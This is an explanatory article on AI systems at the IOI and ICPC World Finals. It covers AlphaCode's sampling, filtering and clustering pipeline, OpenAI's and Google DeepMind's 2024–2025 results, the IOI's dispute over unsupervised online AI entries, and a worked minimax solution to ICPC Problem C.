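# AI system results at the ICPC World Finals and the International Olympiad in Informatics

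## How the contests are scored, and the AlphaCode systems of 2022 and 2023

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) are the leading programming contests for school and university students, respectively. The IOI began in 1989 in Pravetz, Bulgaria. Each country sends up to four students, who compete as individuals. The 2025 event in Sucre, Bolivia, had 330 contestants from 84 countries, according to IOI statistics. The ICPC traces its history to 1970. University teams of three compete in regional rounds, and at most 142 reach the World Finals.

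AI developers have used programming contests to measure problem-solving since the early 2020s. In 2022 the AlphaCode system placed near the middle of the field in online contests. By 2025 AI systems had scored high enough at both the IOI and the World Finals to earn a human contestant gold, though no AI system has received a medal or an official rank. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA scored 535.4 out of 600 points on the 2026 IOI problems, against 498.27 for the best human.

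### What a contest problem asks for

A contest problem describes a task in ordinary language, often within a story, and asks for a program that performs it on any valid input. The contestant sees one or more example inputs with their correct outputs. The contest's grading system, usually called the judge, then runs the submitted program on hidden tests with limits on running time and memory, so a program that gives correct answers too slowly fails.

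*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) includes a medium-difficulty problem called Backspace. The program is given two strings of letters, s and t, and must decide whether a typist can produce t while going through s from left to right. At each letter, the typist either types it or presses Backspace instead, which deletes the last typed letter that remains. For example, "ababa" can produce "ba" but not "bb". The strings can have up to 100,000 letters and the program has two seconds to run, so it can't try every combination of Backspace presses, of which there can be 2^100,000.

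A fast method compares s and t letter by letter, starting from the end. If the letters match, it moves one letter to the left in both. If they differ, the typist must have pressed Backspace instead of typing that letter of s, which also deleted the letter before it, so the method skips two letters of s and compares again. The answer is yes if every letter of t has a match. The program is about twenty lines long. Most of the difficulty is in finding the method from the problem statement and then handling awkward cases correctly.

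### The two sets of rules

| | IOI 2025 | ICPC World Finals 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contestants | Individual school students | University teams of three sharing one computer |
| Time | Two days, five hours each | One session of five hours |
| Problems | Six, three a day | 12 |
| Credit | Up to 100 points per problem, by subtask | Solved or unsolved |
| Submissions | At most 50 per problem | No stated cap, but wrong ones can add penalty time |
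| Languages | C++ | C, C++, Java, Kotlin, Python 3 |
| Gold | About the top twelfth of contestants | Top four teams |

The IOI divides each problem's 100 points among subtasks, which are versions of the problem with easier limits on the input. One subtask might allow lists of up to a thousand numbers where the full problem allows a million, so a slow program can still earn some points. A program's score on a subtask is normally its lowest score on any of that subtask's tests. The judge then adds up the contestant's best score on each subtask across all submissions. In an example from the 2025 IOI rules, one program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, a second earns 0 and 40, and the contestant receives 30 + 40 = 70 points.

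After each submission, contestants learn their score on each subtask. For any subtask the submission doesn't fully solve, they also learn how it failed on one test, such as wrong output or a timeout. The test data stay secret, and contestants have no internet access beyond the judge. The IOI rules for 2026 kept this format and the cap of 50 submissions.

Under the IOI's *Regulations* (2024), the gold threshold is the largest score at which at least one twelfth of all contestants receive gold. A twelfth of the 330 contestants in 2025 is 27.5, so the threshold was the 28th-best score, 438.30 points out of 600. The threshold depends on the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the field, so raw scores from different years are hard to compare.

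The World Finals give no partial credit. The judge accepts a program only if it passes every hidden test. Under the ICPC rules, teams rank by the number of problems they solve, and penalty time separates medal contenders who solve equally many:

penalty time = sum over solved problems of (minutes to acceptance + 20 × earlier wrong submissions)

A team that solves one problem at minute 30 on the first try and another at minute 100 after two rejections has a penalty time of 30 + (100 + 40) = 170 minutes. Attempts at problems the team never solves add no penalty, and neither do programs that fail to compile. Teams in fifth to eighth place earn silver medals, and those in ninth to twelfth earn bronze.

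At the IOI, a wrong submission carries no penalty beyond using up one of the 50 allowed, and two partly correct programs can together earn a full score. At the World Finals, a partly correct program earns no credit, and a wrong submission adds only a 20-minute penalty, which counts only if the team later solves that problem. Under either set of rules, a system that can write thousands of candidate solutions (complete programs that it might submit) needs a way to choose which ones to submit.

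### Codeforces and its ratings

DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory behind AlphaCode, tested its early systems on Codeforces rather than on the ICPC World Finals or the International Olympiad in Informatics. Codeforces is a website that holds contests about once a week, with tens of thousands of participants. A typical online contest has five to ten problems and lasts two or three hours.

Codeforces rates participants with a system similar to the Elo ratings used in chess. Contestants gain points when they place higher than expected from the existing ratings and lose points when they place lower. Problems also have ratings, which in AlphaCode's data range from 800 for the easiest to 3500 for the hardest. The problem Backspace is rated 1500. Contestants cannot see a problem's rating or its topic labels (such as "greedy" or "graphs") until the contest is over.

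A Codeforces percentile needs careful interpretation because it ranks a system against everyone who chose to enter, including beginners. IOI contestants have come through national selection, and World Finals teams through regional contests.

### How AlphaCode worked

DeepMind announced AlphaCode in *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* on 2 February 2022, and *Science* published the research paper on 8 December. The system ran in five stages.

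Li and colleagues first pre-trained transformers, the neural-network design behind most language models, in sizes up to 41 billion parameters. The models learned to predict the next piece of text in 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub. This taught them to write fluent code, but they could still solve very few contest problems.

Fine-tuning, the second stage, used 13,328 past contest problems, most of them with hundreds of correct and incorrect human submissions. Li and colleagues put a label before each problem to mark the accompanying submission as correct or incorrect. When the model later attempted a new problem, the label was always "correct". They also changed the training objective, because ordinary training pushes a model to give some probability to every known solution, while a contestant needs only one that works. They adapted a method called GOLD, which gives each token (a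 short fragment of code) more weight in training if the model already gives it a high probability. The weight was the square root of the model's probability for that token, with a floor of 0.05. This let the model concentrate on the kinds of solution it could write and neglect the rest.

A model trained on the internet may already have seen the answers to the problems used to test it. To prevent this, Li and colleagues used only training data that appeared before any of their test problems. As a check, they submitted one stored solution from each training problem to the validation problems. These solutions solved 4.1% of the validation problems when the two sets were split at random, and none when they were split by date.

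In the third stage, the model wrote up to a million candidates per problem, half in Python and half in C++. To vary the candidates, the system put random topic labels and a random difficulty rating before the problem each time. Using new random labels for each candidate worked slightly better than using the problem's true labels, so variety seems to have helped more than an accurate hint.

The fourth step was filtering, in which the system ran every candidate program on the example tests from the problem statement and discarded the roughly 99% that failed. No candidates remained for about one problem in ten, while many other problems still had thousands, sometimes tens of thousands. Li and colleagues allowed themselves only ten submissions per problem, to stay close to what human contestants do.

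The fifth stage was clustering. Many of the surviving programs differed in their text but computed the same thing, so if one was wrong, the others were too. A separately trained model generated new test inputs from the problem statement, 50 in the reported experiments. The correct outputs for these inputs were unknown, but the method did not need them. It ran the candidates, up to 8,192 per problem, and grouped programs that produced identical outputs. Then it submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group.

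A small invented case shows what this saves. The task is to print the largest sum of any unbroken, non-empty stretch of a list. The statement's example is the list 3, −1, 4, with answer 6. A program that adds up only the positive numbers prints 7, and filtering removes it. Suppose that 1,000 candidates survive and that they behave in three ways:

| Behaviour | Programs | Output for 2, −5, 4 | Output for −3, −2 |
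|---|---|---|---|
| Allows an empty stretch, with sum 0 | 600 | 4 | 0 |
| Adds up the whole list | 300 | 1 | −5 |
| Correct | 100 | 4 | −2 |

All three print 6 on the example. Ten submissions drawn at random from the 1,000 would miss the correct programs about 35% of the time. The two extra inputs separate the candidates into three groups, so three submissions, one from each group, are certain to include a correct program. Li and colleagues found that submitting from the largest group first worked best, perhaps because correct programs agree while incorrect ones go wrong in many different ways. Here, that order wastes a submission because more programs share the most common mistake than give the right answer.

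On 117 validation problems, with ten submissions each, the 41-billion-parameter model solved 16.9% when it wrote 1,000 candidates per problem, 23.9% with 10,000, 28.2% with 100,000 and 31.8% with a million. Each tenfold increase added a little less than the one before. Clustering raised the last figure to 34.2%. A selection procedure that always found a correct program when there was one among the candidates would have scored well above that, so the system was regularly writing correct solutions and then failing to submit them.

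### The Codeforces test

To compare AlphaCode with people, Li and colleagues used all ten Codeforces contests from December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. They submitted the programs after the contests ended but simulated a live run, with 3,750 of Google's TPUv4 chips and 3,750 of its TPUv4i chips generating candidates for the length of each contest. The scoring accounted for simulated submission times and wrong attempts.

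On average, 54.3% of participants did better than AlphaCode, which puts it just below the median. The figure ranged from 20.9% in its best contest to 73.9% in its worst. The average also depends on how fast one assumes the system to be. It would have been 48.4% with the smallest possible time penalties and 77.2% with the largest. Li and colleagues estimated a Codeforces rating of 1238, within the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. They suspect this ranking is higher because stronger users enter contests more often, so the participants in a given contest are stronger on average than active users as a whole.

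AlphaCode's results on individual problems were less impressive than its ranking. In the first of three evaluation runs, it solved 15 problems across the ten contests, 12 of them rated 1100 or less. Solving one or two easy problems per contest was enough to place near the middle, because a large share of the human entrants solved no more than that. When the team lifted the limit of ten submissions in the later runs, its average ranking improved to 48.8%, but it needed an average of 28.8 submissions per solved problem, compared with 2.4 under the limit. It solved one problem rated 900 only after 359 wrong attempts. The hardest problem it solved in these contests was rated 1800, and it succeeded after 91 wrong attempts.

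The test had some flaws, mostly small. Where a problem allowed several correct outputs, the team replaced the printed example output with the one most human solutions gave. This made filtering easier and affected about five of the problems that AlphaCode solved. The team also counted some programs that looked certain to fail as wrong without submitting them, which could only lower the score.

There is decent evidence that the system was not copying from its training data. Li and colleagues searched its correct solutions for long passages shared with that data and found mainly boilerplate for reading input, at rates similar to those in human solutions. They also rewrote five problem statements to make the required algorithm plainer. On one of them, the share of correct candidates from a smaller, one-billion-parameter model rose from 12% to 55%. The model could often write the program once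 told what to compute, but was weaker at working that out from the problem statement.

Training and sampling each took hundreds of petaFLOPS-days of computation. One petaFLOPS-day is the computation done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second.

### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system that kept AlphaCode's stages but used different models. It started from Gemini Pro, a general-purpose language model, whereas AlphaCode had started from models trained mainly on code. The team fine-tuned Gemini Pro on about 15,000 problems with 30 million human programs, then briefly on a smaller, higher-quality set, varying the settings to get a family of models with different outputs. Together, these models generated up to a million candidate programs per problem, now all in C++ because the team found that its Python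 samples were worse.

Filtering on the example tests removed about 95% of the candidates, compared with 99% for AlphaCode, and left about 50,000 per problem. The system clustered these by behaviour as before and kept the ten largest groups. In a new step, a second fine-tuned copy of Gemini Pro gave each remaining program a score between 0 and 1, its estimated chance of being correct, and the system submitted the highest-scoring program from each group.

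Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests with more than 8,000 participants each. It solved 43% of them within ten attempts, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. Its estimated ranking was at the 85th percentile, up from the 46th for AlphaCode, and in its two best contests it beat more than 99.5% of participants. Like the 2022 result, this ranking was based on simulated timing rather than live participation.

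AlphaCode 2 needed around 100 candidates per problem to match AlphaCode's results with a million. The better underlying model made up for a ten-thousandfold reduction in sampling, and later systems also improved more through better models than through better selection. Selection methods remained in use, however: OpenAI's o1-ioi used sampling and clustering on the 2024 IOI problems, and in 2026 Ficek and colleagues described a method that generates up to 200 candidates at a time, groups them by similarity and submits ten representatives.

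### The distance to medal level

Both AlphaCode systems fell well short of medal standard at either contest. The exact gap is unknown because DeepMind reported no IOI or World Finals score for them, but the evidence from Codeforces problems consistently supports this conclusion. On the test problems in their own dataset, Li and colleagues found that the largest AlphaCode model, with 100,000 candidates, solved 69.5% of those rated 800 to 1100, 13.8% of those rated 2000 to 2300, and none of the 12 rated 3200 or more. Even these rates are too high. When the team checked 50 accepted solutions from a smaller model by hand, 46% were wrong or, more often, too slow, and a real judge would have rejected them.

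The model also did poorly on problems that call for dynamic programming, a staple of both contests. This technique builds an answer from stored answers to smaller versions of the same problem. The model did comparatively well on problems about sorting or bit manipulation. With 10,000 candidates, it solved 8.8% of the dynamic programming problems, compared with 33.8% of those involving bitmasks.

AlphaCode 2 was much stronger, but reaching the 85th percentile in an open online contest is well below the standard of the top twelfth of an IOI field. At the 2025 World Finals, the fourth-placed team, the last to receive gold, solved nine of the 12 problems. AlphaCode 2 had solved fewer than half of the problems in contests open to people with a far broader range of ability, using a million candidate programs for each problem. Google DeepMind wrote at the time that the system needed too much trial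 and error, cost too much to run at scale, and relied heavily on being able to filter out bad programs. It added that much work remained before any system could reliably match the best human programmers.

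## The International Olympiad in Informatics in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI ran its o1-ioi system on the IOI problems during the 2024 contest. The system scored 213 out of 600 points, four short of a bronze medal. In 2025 another OpenAI system scored 533.29, far above the gold threshold and behind only five of the 330 contestants. The 2024 system relied on an elaborate pipeline, similar to AlphaCode's, to choose what to submit. The 2025 system used stronger general-purpose models and a much simpler selection method.

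### How o1-ioi worked

OpenAI's starting point was o1, a reasoning model it announced in September 2024. Before answering, o1 writes a long chain of reasoning in which it can split a problem into steps, find a mistake or try another approach. OpenAI developed this ability with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Programming suits this method because automated tests can check whether a program works.

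El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, simulated Codeforces contests from December 2023 and 2024. They estimated a rating of 1673 (89th percentile) for o1 and 808 (11th percentile) for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without the reasoning training. To make o1-ioi, they continued o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems, C++ and the IOI's submission format. Unlike AlphaCode's models, o1-ioi could test a program while writing it and revise it before giving an answer.

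The team built a selection pipeline around the model to fit the IOI's scoring by subtask. The system attempted each subtask separately, using a version of the problem statement without the information about the other subtasks, and generated thousands of candidate solutions. The exact number is unclear because El-Kishky and colleagues give 10,000 per subtask in describing the method but 10,000 per problem in describing the contest. IOI problems have several subtasks each, so the total could be several times larger under the first figure.

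The system then clustered the candidates by behaviour, much as AlphaCode had done, using 256 random test inputs per subtask. The model wrote programs to generate these inputs and other programs to check that they obeyed the subtask's limits. The pipeline kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it.

Each candidate received a score that combined a learned estimate of its quality with its errors on the generated inputs and its failures on the public examples. The ranking of clusters followed from these scores:

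cluster score = average score of its programs − penalty for submissions already made from it

Suppose one cluster averages 0.80 and another 0.70 (invented numbers), and each submission lowers a cluster's score by 0.06. After two unsuccessful submissions, the first cluster's score is 0.68, so the system submits from the second. This stops a common mistake from using up all 50 submissions. The team set the actual weights by random search, replaying the submission process on problems from earlier IOIs.

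During the contest, the system cycled through the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and submitted the best program from the best cluster. It stopped working on a subtask once a program earned full marks. If a harder subtask included all the inputs of the solved one, the system could also discard any candidate for the harder subtask whose outputs on those inputs differed from the solved subtask's outputs.

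### What the pipeline was worth

o1-ioi scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, which placed it at the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 at random would have given 156 points on average, so the selection strategy added 57. When the team raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection strategy, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. OpenAI had first published these figures in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1.

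The score of 362.14 is not comparable to a contestant's because, with 10,000 submissions, the judge selects the best programs instead of the system. The result roughly measures how good the programs in the pool were. Submitting everything scored 206 points more than choosing at random, and the pipeline recovered a little over a quarter of that difference. As with AlphaCode, the system often wrote a better program than the ones it submitted.

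OpenAI said the 2024 run took place under the same conditions as the human contest, meaning the same time and submission limits. Those limits did not cover hardware, and a contestant at one workstation can't write thousands of complete programs and compare their outputs.

Tests on Codeforces show more clearly how much each part of the pipeline contributed. El-Kishky and colleagues estimated a rating of 1807 for o1-ioi with no selection strategy, 2092 when it discarded programs that failed the public tests, and 2214 with the full pipeline. The simple public-test filter accounted for about 70% of the improvement. The clustering and learned scoring helped less than their complexity might suggest.

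### o3 on the same problems

OpenAI later tested o3, the successor to o1 trained with more reinforcement learning, on the 2024 problems. This time the model received each complete problem in a single prompt. It generated 1,024 candidates per problem, and the team submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation, without clustering the candidates or treating subtasks separately. o3 scored 395.64, about 36 points above the gold threshold.

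Part of the explanation is that o3 did some of the checking itself. When a problem's answers were hard to verify, it often wrote a second, brute-force program that was slow but simple enough to trust, then compared the two programs' results on small inputs. One published example tries random strings of up to four letters and reports any mismatch. AlphaCode's generated inputs had lacked correct outputs, which the brute-force program supplies for small cases. El-Kishky and colleagues report that this strategy emerged during training, without anyone designing it for the contest.

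They conclude that the learned strategies made the hand-built pipeline unnecessary. That is correct for reaching gold on these six problems, since o3 beat o1-ioi by more than 180 points under the same cap, with at most about a tenth as many candidates. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from self-checking, because o3 also had more training and newer data. The team also didn't report a score for o3 with the old pipeline, so the clustering might have added points to o3 too. Selection remained useful for weaker models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, relied on clustering and ranking to bring an open-weight model to gold level on the 2025 problems.

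The o3 score also came from a run after the contest, when the problems and solutions were public. The model's training data ended before IOI 2024, and a search of that data did not find the problems, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the score. But nobody outside OpenAI supervised the test.

### Expectations in June 2025

Models available to ordinary customers had much weaker results. *Humanity's Last Code Exam*, published in June 2025 by researchers at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, tested 12 models on 235 problems from the IOI and the ICPC World Finals between 2010 and 2024, with five attempts at each problem. On the 89 IOI problems, the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting, had an 8.26% chance of getting full marks on a problem in one attempt.

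Even with partial credit, the three models that the researchers compared with medallists scored 89 to 138 points on the 2024 problems, counting the best of five attempts. Bronze that year required 217. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on some older contests, and the researchers credited it with one silver-level and five bronze-level results.

The Huawei team suspected that the IOI's format was partly to blame. IOI problems usually require a function that the judge calls, sometimes many times in one test, while much of the available training data consists of programs that read an input and print an answer. The team also found that solutions with longer reasoning were more often correct, and saw no sign yet of this trend levelling off. It predicted gold-level results "in the near future".

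These low scores are compatible with o3's 395.64, because the benchmark did not include the full o3 model and allowed five attempts where OpenAI had generated 1,024. The researchers acknowledged that more attempts would probably have raised the scores, and said they stopped at five because of price and response time. Their results were a fair guide to what a customer could get from a few attempts, but a poor guide to what a developer could do with its strongest model and far more computing power. OpenAI reached gold level at the IOI within about two months.

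### OpenAI's result in 2025

OpenAI's 2025 system scored 100, 75.29 and 93 on the first day's three problems and 100, 65 and 100 on the second day's, for a total of 533.29. The gold threshold was 438.30, and the best human contestant scored 591.23. More than half of the points the system missed were on the fifth problem.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) describes the method as OpenAI explained it. OpenAI did not train a model specifically for the IOI and used an ensemble of general-purpose reasoning models. According to the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, the best model in the ensemble was the one that had recently reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), with no changes. Another model and a basic heuristic chose which programs to submit.

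| | o1-ioi | o3 | OpenAI's 2025 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | IOI 2024 | IOI 2024 | IOI 2025 |
| Time of run | During the contest | Afterwards | During the contest |
| Models | o1 with extra training on code | o3 | Several general-purpose models |
| Candidates | 10,000 per subtask or per problem | 1,024 per problem | Undisclosed |
| Choice of submissions | Clustering, scoring and subtask rules | The 50 with the most computation | Another model and a basic heuristic |
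| Score | 213 | 395.64 | 533.29 |
| Gold threshold | About 360 | About 360 | 438.30 |

OpenAI's entries rose from the 49th percentile of human contestants in 2024 to the 98th in 2025. The 2025 result supports the view that better models reduce the need for contest-specific engineering, but the system still needed a procedure to pick its submissions. OpenAI has not disclosed how many candidates that procedure chose from. Brown expected that within another year the model alone might outperform any selection procedure the team could devise.

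### The AI competition and its supervision

The 2025 result came from an experimental AI competition that ran alongside the human one, on the same problems. The General Assembly and the International Committee both dealt with it. The Assembly brings together delegates from the participating countries during each IOI, and the Committee, a smaller group of elected members and hosts, runs the organisation's affairs.

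At the opening Assembly meeting, Sun Teck Tan, the IOI's president, presented the competition as a pioneer project. The IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings* (2025) list the competition's aims as measuring the state of AI, encouraging responsible development and fostering collaboration between people and AI. Tan also included it among his ideas for raising revenue, and in the same report he thanked OpenAI as one of the IOI's new sponsors.

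IOI (2025) also published the minutes of the International Committee, which show that most of its members had little warning of the plan. It had come out of sponsorship discussions that Tan held with the treasurer and with Luca Versari of the technical committee. When Tan described it to his colleagues shortly before the contest, no company had signed an agreement about taking part, and only the one company coming to Sucre had a protocol to follow. Ben Burton, Tan's predecessor, warned that the IMO had faced an immense backlash over AI companies, and hoped that AI would not overshadow the students in the press. Other members accepted that people would run AI on the problems after the contest, but thought it was different for AI to compete at the same time as the contestants.

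The committee then drafted publicity rules. Companies had to get the IOI's approval before publishing, wait a week from the start of the closing ceremony, and not mention other AI companies in their results. The on-site company could state that IOI staff had verified that its run involved no meaningful human interaction. Online companies had to state that they had followed the contestants' time and submission limits, but that nobody had verified or supervised their runs for such interaction. The draft described online participation as verified "only by the honour system".

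On the eve of the first contest day, Tan apologised to the Assembly for poor communication and explained that one company would compete on site under supervision and four would compete elsewhere, where the organisers could not guarantee the extent of human intervention. The committee's minutes of an earlier conversation mention two remote companies, starting an hour into each contest day. Versari said the organisers had approached more than six companies.

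Mexico's delegates asked what the companies were paying, and Versari said he couldn't answer. When Canada's delegates asked again, Fredrik Niemelä, a committee member, said only that he felt it was not enough, and others said exact figures had to stay private. Within the committee, the treasurer had called the amounts substantial. New Zealand's delegation wanted a vote, and Luxembourg's said its main concern was the lack of transparency. According to the IOI's Assembly minutes, anger on this point came up several times.

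Indonesia's delegation then called for a straw poll, in which a solid majority indicated that they were "mostly okay" with the next day's competition. According to the minutes, which give no count, the poll implied neither satisfaction with the details nor support for AI competitions at later IOIs. The poll also took place when the problems were about to go out and the companies were ready to start.

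### How far the conditions can be checked

OpenAI competed in the online track, so it was not the supervised company. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI said that its system had outperformed every other AI entrant. The minutes of both bodies do not name any of the five entrants or give AI scores, and the companies were barred from discussing one another, so outsiders have little evidence to check her claim.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI emphasised that its system had the same five-hour time limit and 50-submission cap as the contestants. This matches what the IOI required of online entrants. The article omits the other half of the required statement, that nobody had verified that the system received no human help. Someone who read only the article could easily assume that the system was supervised in the same way as the contestants.

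The score is probably the most reliable part of the result. Before the contest, the technical committee gave AI entrants a way to connect to the IOI's grading system, which could then score and count their submissions. Readers have to trust OpenAI that nobody there guided the system during those five hours. There is no evidence that anyone did, and the high scores that other developers later reported on the same problems make the result plausible without such help. Still, an unsupervised run by a sponsor is weaker evidence than a supervised one, and OpenAI's financial tie to the IOI gave delegates an understandable reason to want the terms made public.

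### What the IOI decided afterwards

The dispute resurfaced later in the week, when New Zealand's delegation moved to remove Tan as president and included the lack of transparency about the AI competition among its reasons. The motion received 39 votes in favor and 34 against, with three abstentions, but failed because it needed two-thirds. Much of the debate concerned Tan's remarks about gay people and his speech at the opening ceremony.

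Delegates were more favourable to AI competitions once they had time to discuss them. In a straw poll at a group session during the same IOI, they voted 32 to 1 in favour, with strong support for allowing only on-site entries. The scientific committee, which oversees the problems, also preferred on-site entries. It wanted companies to bring their own hardware and the IOI to monitor and enforce limits, to prevent leaks of the problems and hidden human help. In a written report after the event, the committee recommended that the IOI officially accept only on-site results in future. Under that rule, OpenAI's score of 533.29 would not have counted as an official result.

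The International Committee discussed the subject again the following winter. IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026) record that Tan intended to hold a more formal AI contest at IOI 2026, and that the secretary corrected this, saying the committee had not yet agreed to one. The committee members set up a working group, and Niemelä stressed that they would need a clear plan by June.

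## The ICPC World Finals of September 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran AI systems on the problems of the 2025 ICPC World Finals, held in Baku, Azerbaijan, on 4 September. Both companies announced their results on 17 September. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, one more than the best university team. Google DeepMind's system solved 10, which would have placed it second among the university teams.

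### The human contest

The final scoreboard from ICPC (2025) lists 139 teams. St. Petersburg State University won with 11 problems solved, all except Problem C:

| Problem | A | B | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute of acceptance | 255 | 53 | 37 | 150 | 20 | 298 | 195 | 42 | 81 | 128 | 19 |
| Earlier wrong submissions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

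The acceptance times add up to 1,278 minutes. Ten wrong submissions at 20 minutes each add another 200, for a penalty time of 1,478.

St. Petersburg won the title by solving Problem G on its third attempt, two minutes before the end. Only one other team solved it. Without it, St. Petersburg and the University of Tokyo would each have had ten problems, and Tokyo would have won on penalty time, with 1,116 minutes to St. Petersburg's 1,140.

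The fourteen teams ranked fourth to 17th each solved nine problems. Tsinghua University took the last gold medal with a penalty time of 865 minutes, and Peking University got silver with 887. The Codeforces user chenjb (2025), in *Comments on World Finals Baku's Problemset*, complained that penalty time alone separated a gold medal from no medal. Both AI systems solved more than nine problems, so disputes about their timing or penalties cannot affect whether they reached gold level.

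### OpenAI's run

According to a statement by Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), the system received the problems in the same PDF as the teams. It solved 11 problems on the first try each and the hardest on the ninth, making 20 submissions in all. The eight wrong submissions would have added 160 minutes of penalty time, which could not have changed its place because nobody else solved all 12.

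GPT-5, which was already available to the public, and an unreleased experimental model wrote candidate solutions. Both were general-purpose reasoning models that OpenAI had not trained specifically for the ICPC. The experimental model also chose which candidates to submit. GPT-5 produced correct programs for 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the remaining one.

*How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory* (Crouse, 2025) draws on an interview with OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky, who led the research and was in Baku. He said that both models made several attempts at the problems and that the experimental model solved the last one on its second attempt. This is consistent with nine submissions if GPT-5 wrote seven of the eight rejected programs. El-Kishky also described GPT-5 as the faster model and the experimental one as the more powerful.

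The system could write several programs for a problem, test them and discard the bad ones before submitting one, so a "first submission" was not necessarily a model's first attempt. GPT-5's 11 correct answers also depended partly on the stronger model that selected them. The public score does not show how often GPT-5 would have chosen correctly on its own.

Rohaninejad said the system had no bespoke test-time harness, meaning no extra software built to steer the models during this contest. At the IOI a month earlier, OpenAI had used a model and a basic heuristic to choose which solutions to submit. In Baku, a model chose them alone, and only one problem needed more than one submission.

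### Google DeepMind's run

Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model that explores several lines of thought in parallel. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that several Gemini agents each proposed a solution to a problem, ran their programs and tests in terminals, and then revised their solutions based on all the agents' attempts so far.

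AlphaCode wrote each candidate program independently, but Gemini's agents could drop an approach that had failed elsewhere or build on one that had partly worked. Lin and Cheng also credit reinforcement learning on very hard programming problems, in which the model learned from feedback on its results. They do not say how many agents worked on each problem or how many rounds of revision the agents did.

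The system started ten minutes after the human teams. It solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. The St. Petersburg team solved its eighth problem at minute 150.

Lin and Cheng give a combined time of 677 minutes for the ten problems, far below Tokyo's 1,116. They don't say whether this includes penalties for wrong submissions or the ten-minute late start, but the system would rank second either way. Counting the delay on every problem would add 100 minutes, and penalties could add 140 more, since the system reportedly made 17 submissions for its ten solved problems. The total would then be 917 minutes.

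SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025) put the two systems in first and second place. This ranking is correct only if each system is compared with the universities separately. If the systems and universities were ranked together, St. Petersburg would come second with 11 problems solved, and Gemini would come third with ten.

At least one human team solved each of the two problems that Gemini missed. Lin and Cheng also report that, in internal studies, a similar version of the model reached gold level on the 2023 and 2024 World Finals problems. Those studies are weaker evidence because the problems had been public for a year or more.

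### Problem C

Problem C concerns a network of ducts that carries liquid to a set of reservoirs. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, and the task is to fill all the reservoirs as quickly as possible. Partial openings allow infinitely many configurations, so a program can't try them all. Four human teams submitted one program each, and the judge rejected all four. Both AI systems solved the problem, and Gemini did so within its first half hour.

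Lin and Cheng outline Gemini's solution, which begins by giving each reservoir a priority value, a number for how much to favour it over the others. The reasoning is easiest to follow for reservoirs of equal size. Let fᵢ(x) be the rate at which reservoir i fills under configuration x. The slowest reservoir determines when the job is finished, so the goal is the configuration with the largest minimum rate:

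max over x of [ min over i of fᵢ(x) ]

This is hard to find directly, because sending more liquid to one reservoir can leave too little for another. It becomes much easier if the priorities are fixed as nonnegative weights wᵢ that sum to 1. The program then only has to find the configuration with the largest weighted total, Σ wᵢfᵢ(x).

Dynamic programming solves this easier version. A litre of liquid that reaches reservoir i is worth wᵢ. The program works backwards from the reservoirs, calculating what a litre is worth at each junction, which is what it is worth if sent down the best duct leading out. The best plan sends everything at a junction down that duct, so the program no longer needs to consider partial openings.

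The minimax theorem links the two versions:

max over x of [ min over w of Σ wᵢfᵢ(x) ] = min over w of [ max over x of Σ wᵢfᵢ(x) ]

The left side is the original problem, since a configuration's weighted total is lowest when all the weight is on the slowest reservoir. The right side is the best weighted total under the priorities that make it smallest. The two sides are equal here because partly open ducts can blend any two configurations into one between them.

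An invented case with two ducts and two reservoirs shows how this works. If all the liquid goes down duct P, reservoir 1 receives 12 litres a minute and reservoir 2 receives 2. If it all goes down duct Q, they receive 3 and 8. The slower reservoir fills at only 2 litres a minute with P alone and 3 with Q alone. The weighted totals for three choices of priorities are:

| Priority of reservoir 1 | Priority of reservoir 2 | Total using P | Total using Q | Better total |
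|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

The smallest possible value in the last column is 6, so by the theorem the slower reservoir's maximum fill rate is 6 litres a minute. Sending a third of the liquid down P and the rest down Q achieves this rate, since reservoir 1 receives 4 + 2 = 6 litres a minute and reservoir 2 receives 2/3 + 16/3 = 6.

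Gemini then used ternary search to find the best priorities. The better total, plotted against the priorities, forms a bowl with a single lowest level. The search compares the totals at two points, one third and two thirds of the way along the current range. The minimum can't lie in the outer third next to the point with the higher total, so the search drops that third and repeats. Forty rounds shrink the range to less than a ten-millionth of its original width.

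With three reservoirs, the program can choose two priorities freely, and these determine the third. For each value it tries for the first priority, it runs a complete search for the second. Forty rounds in each search would need 6,400 runs of the dynamic programming step, which is practical if each run is quick.

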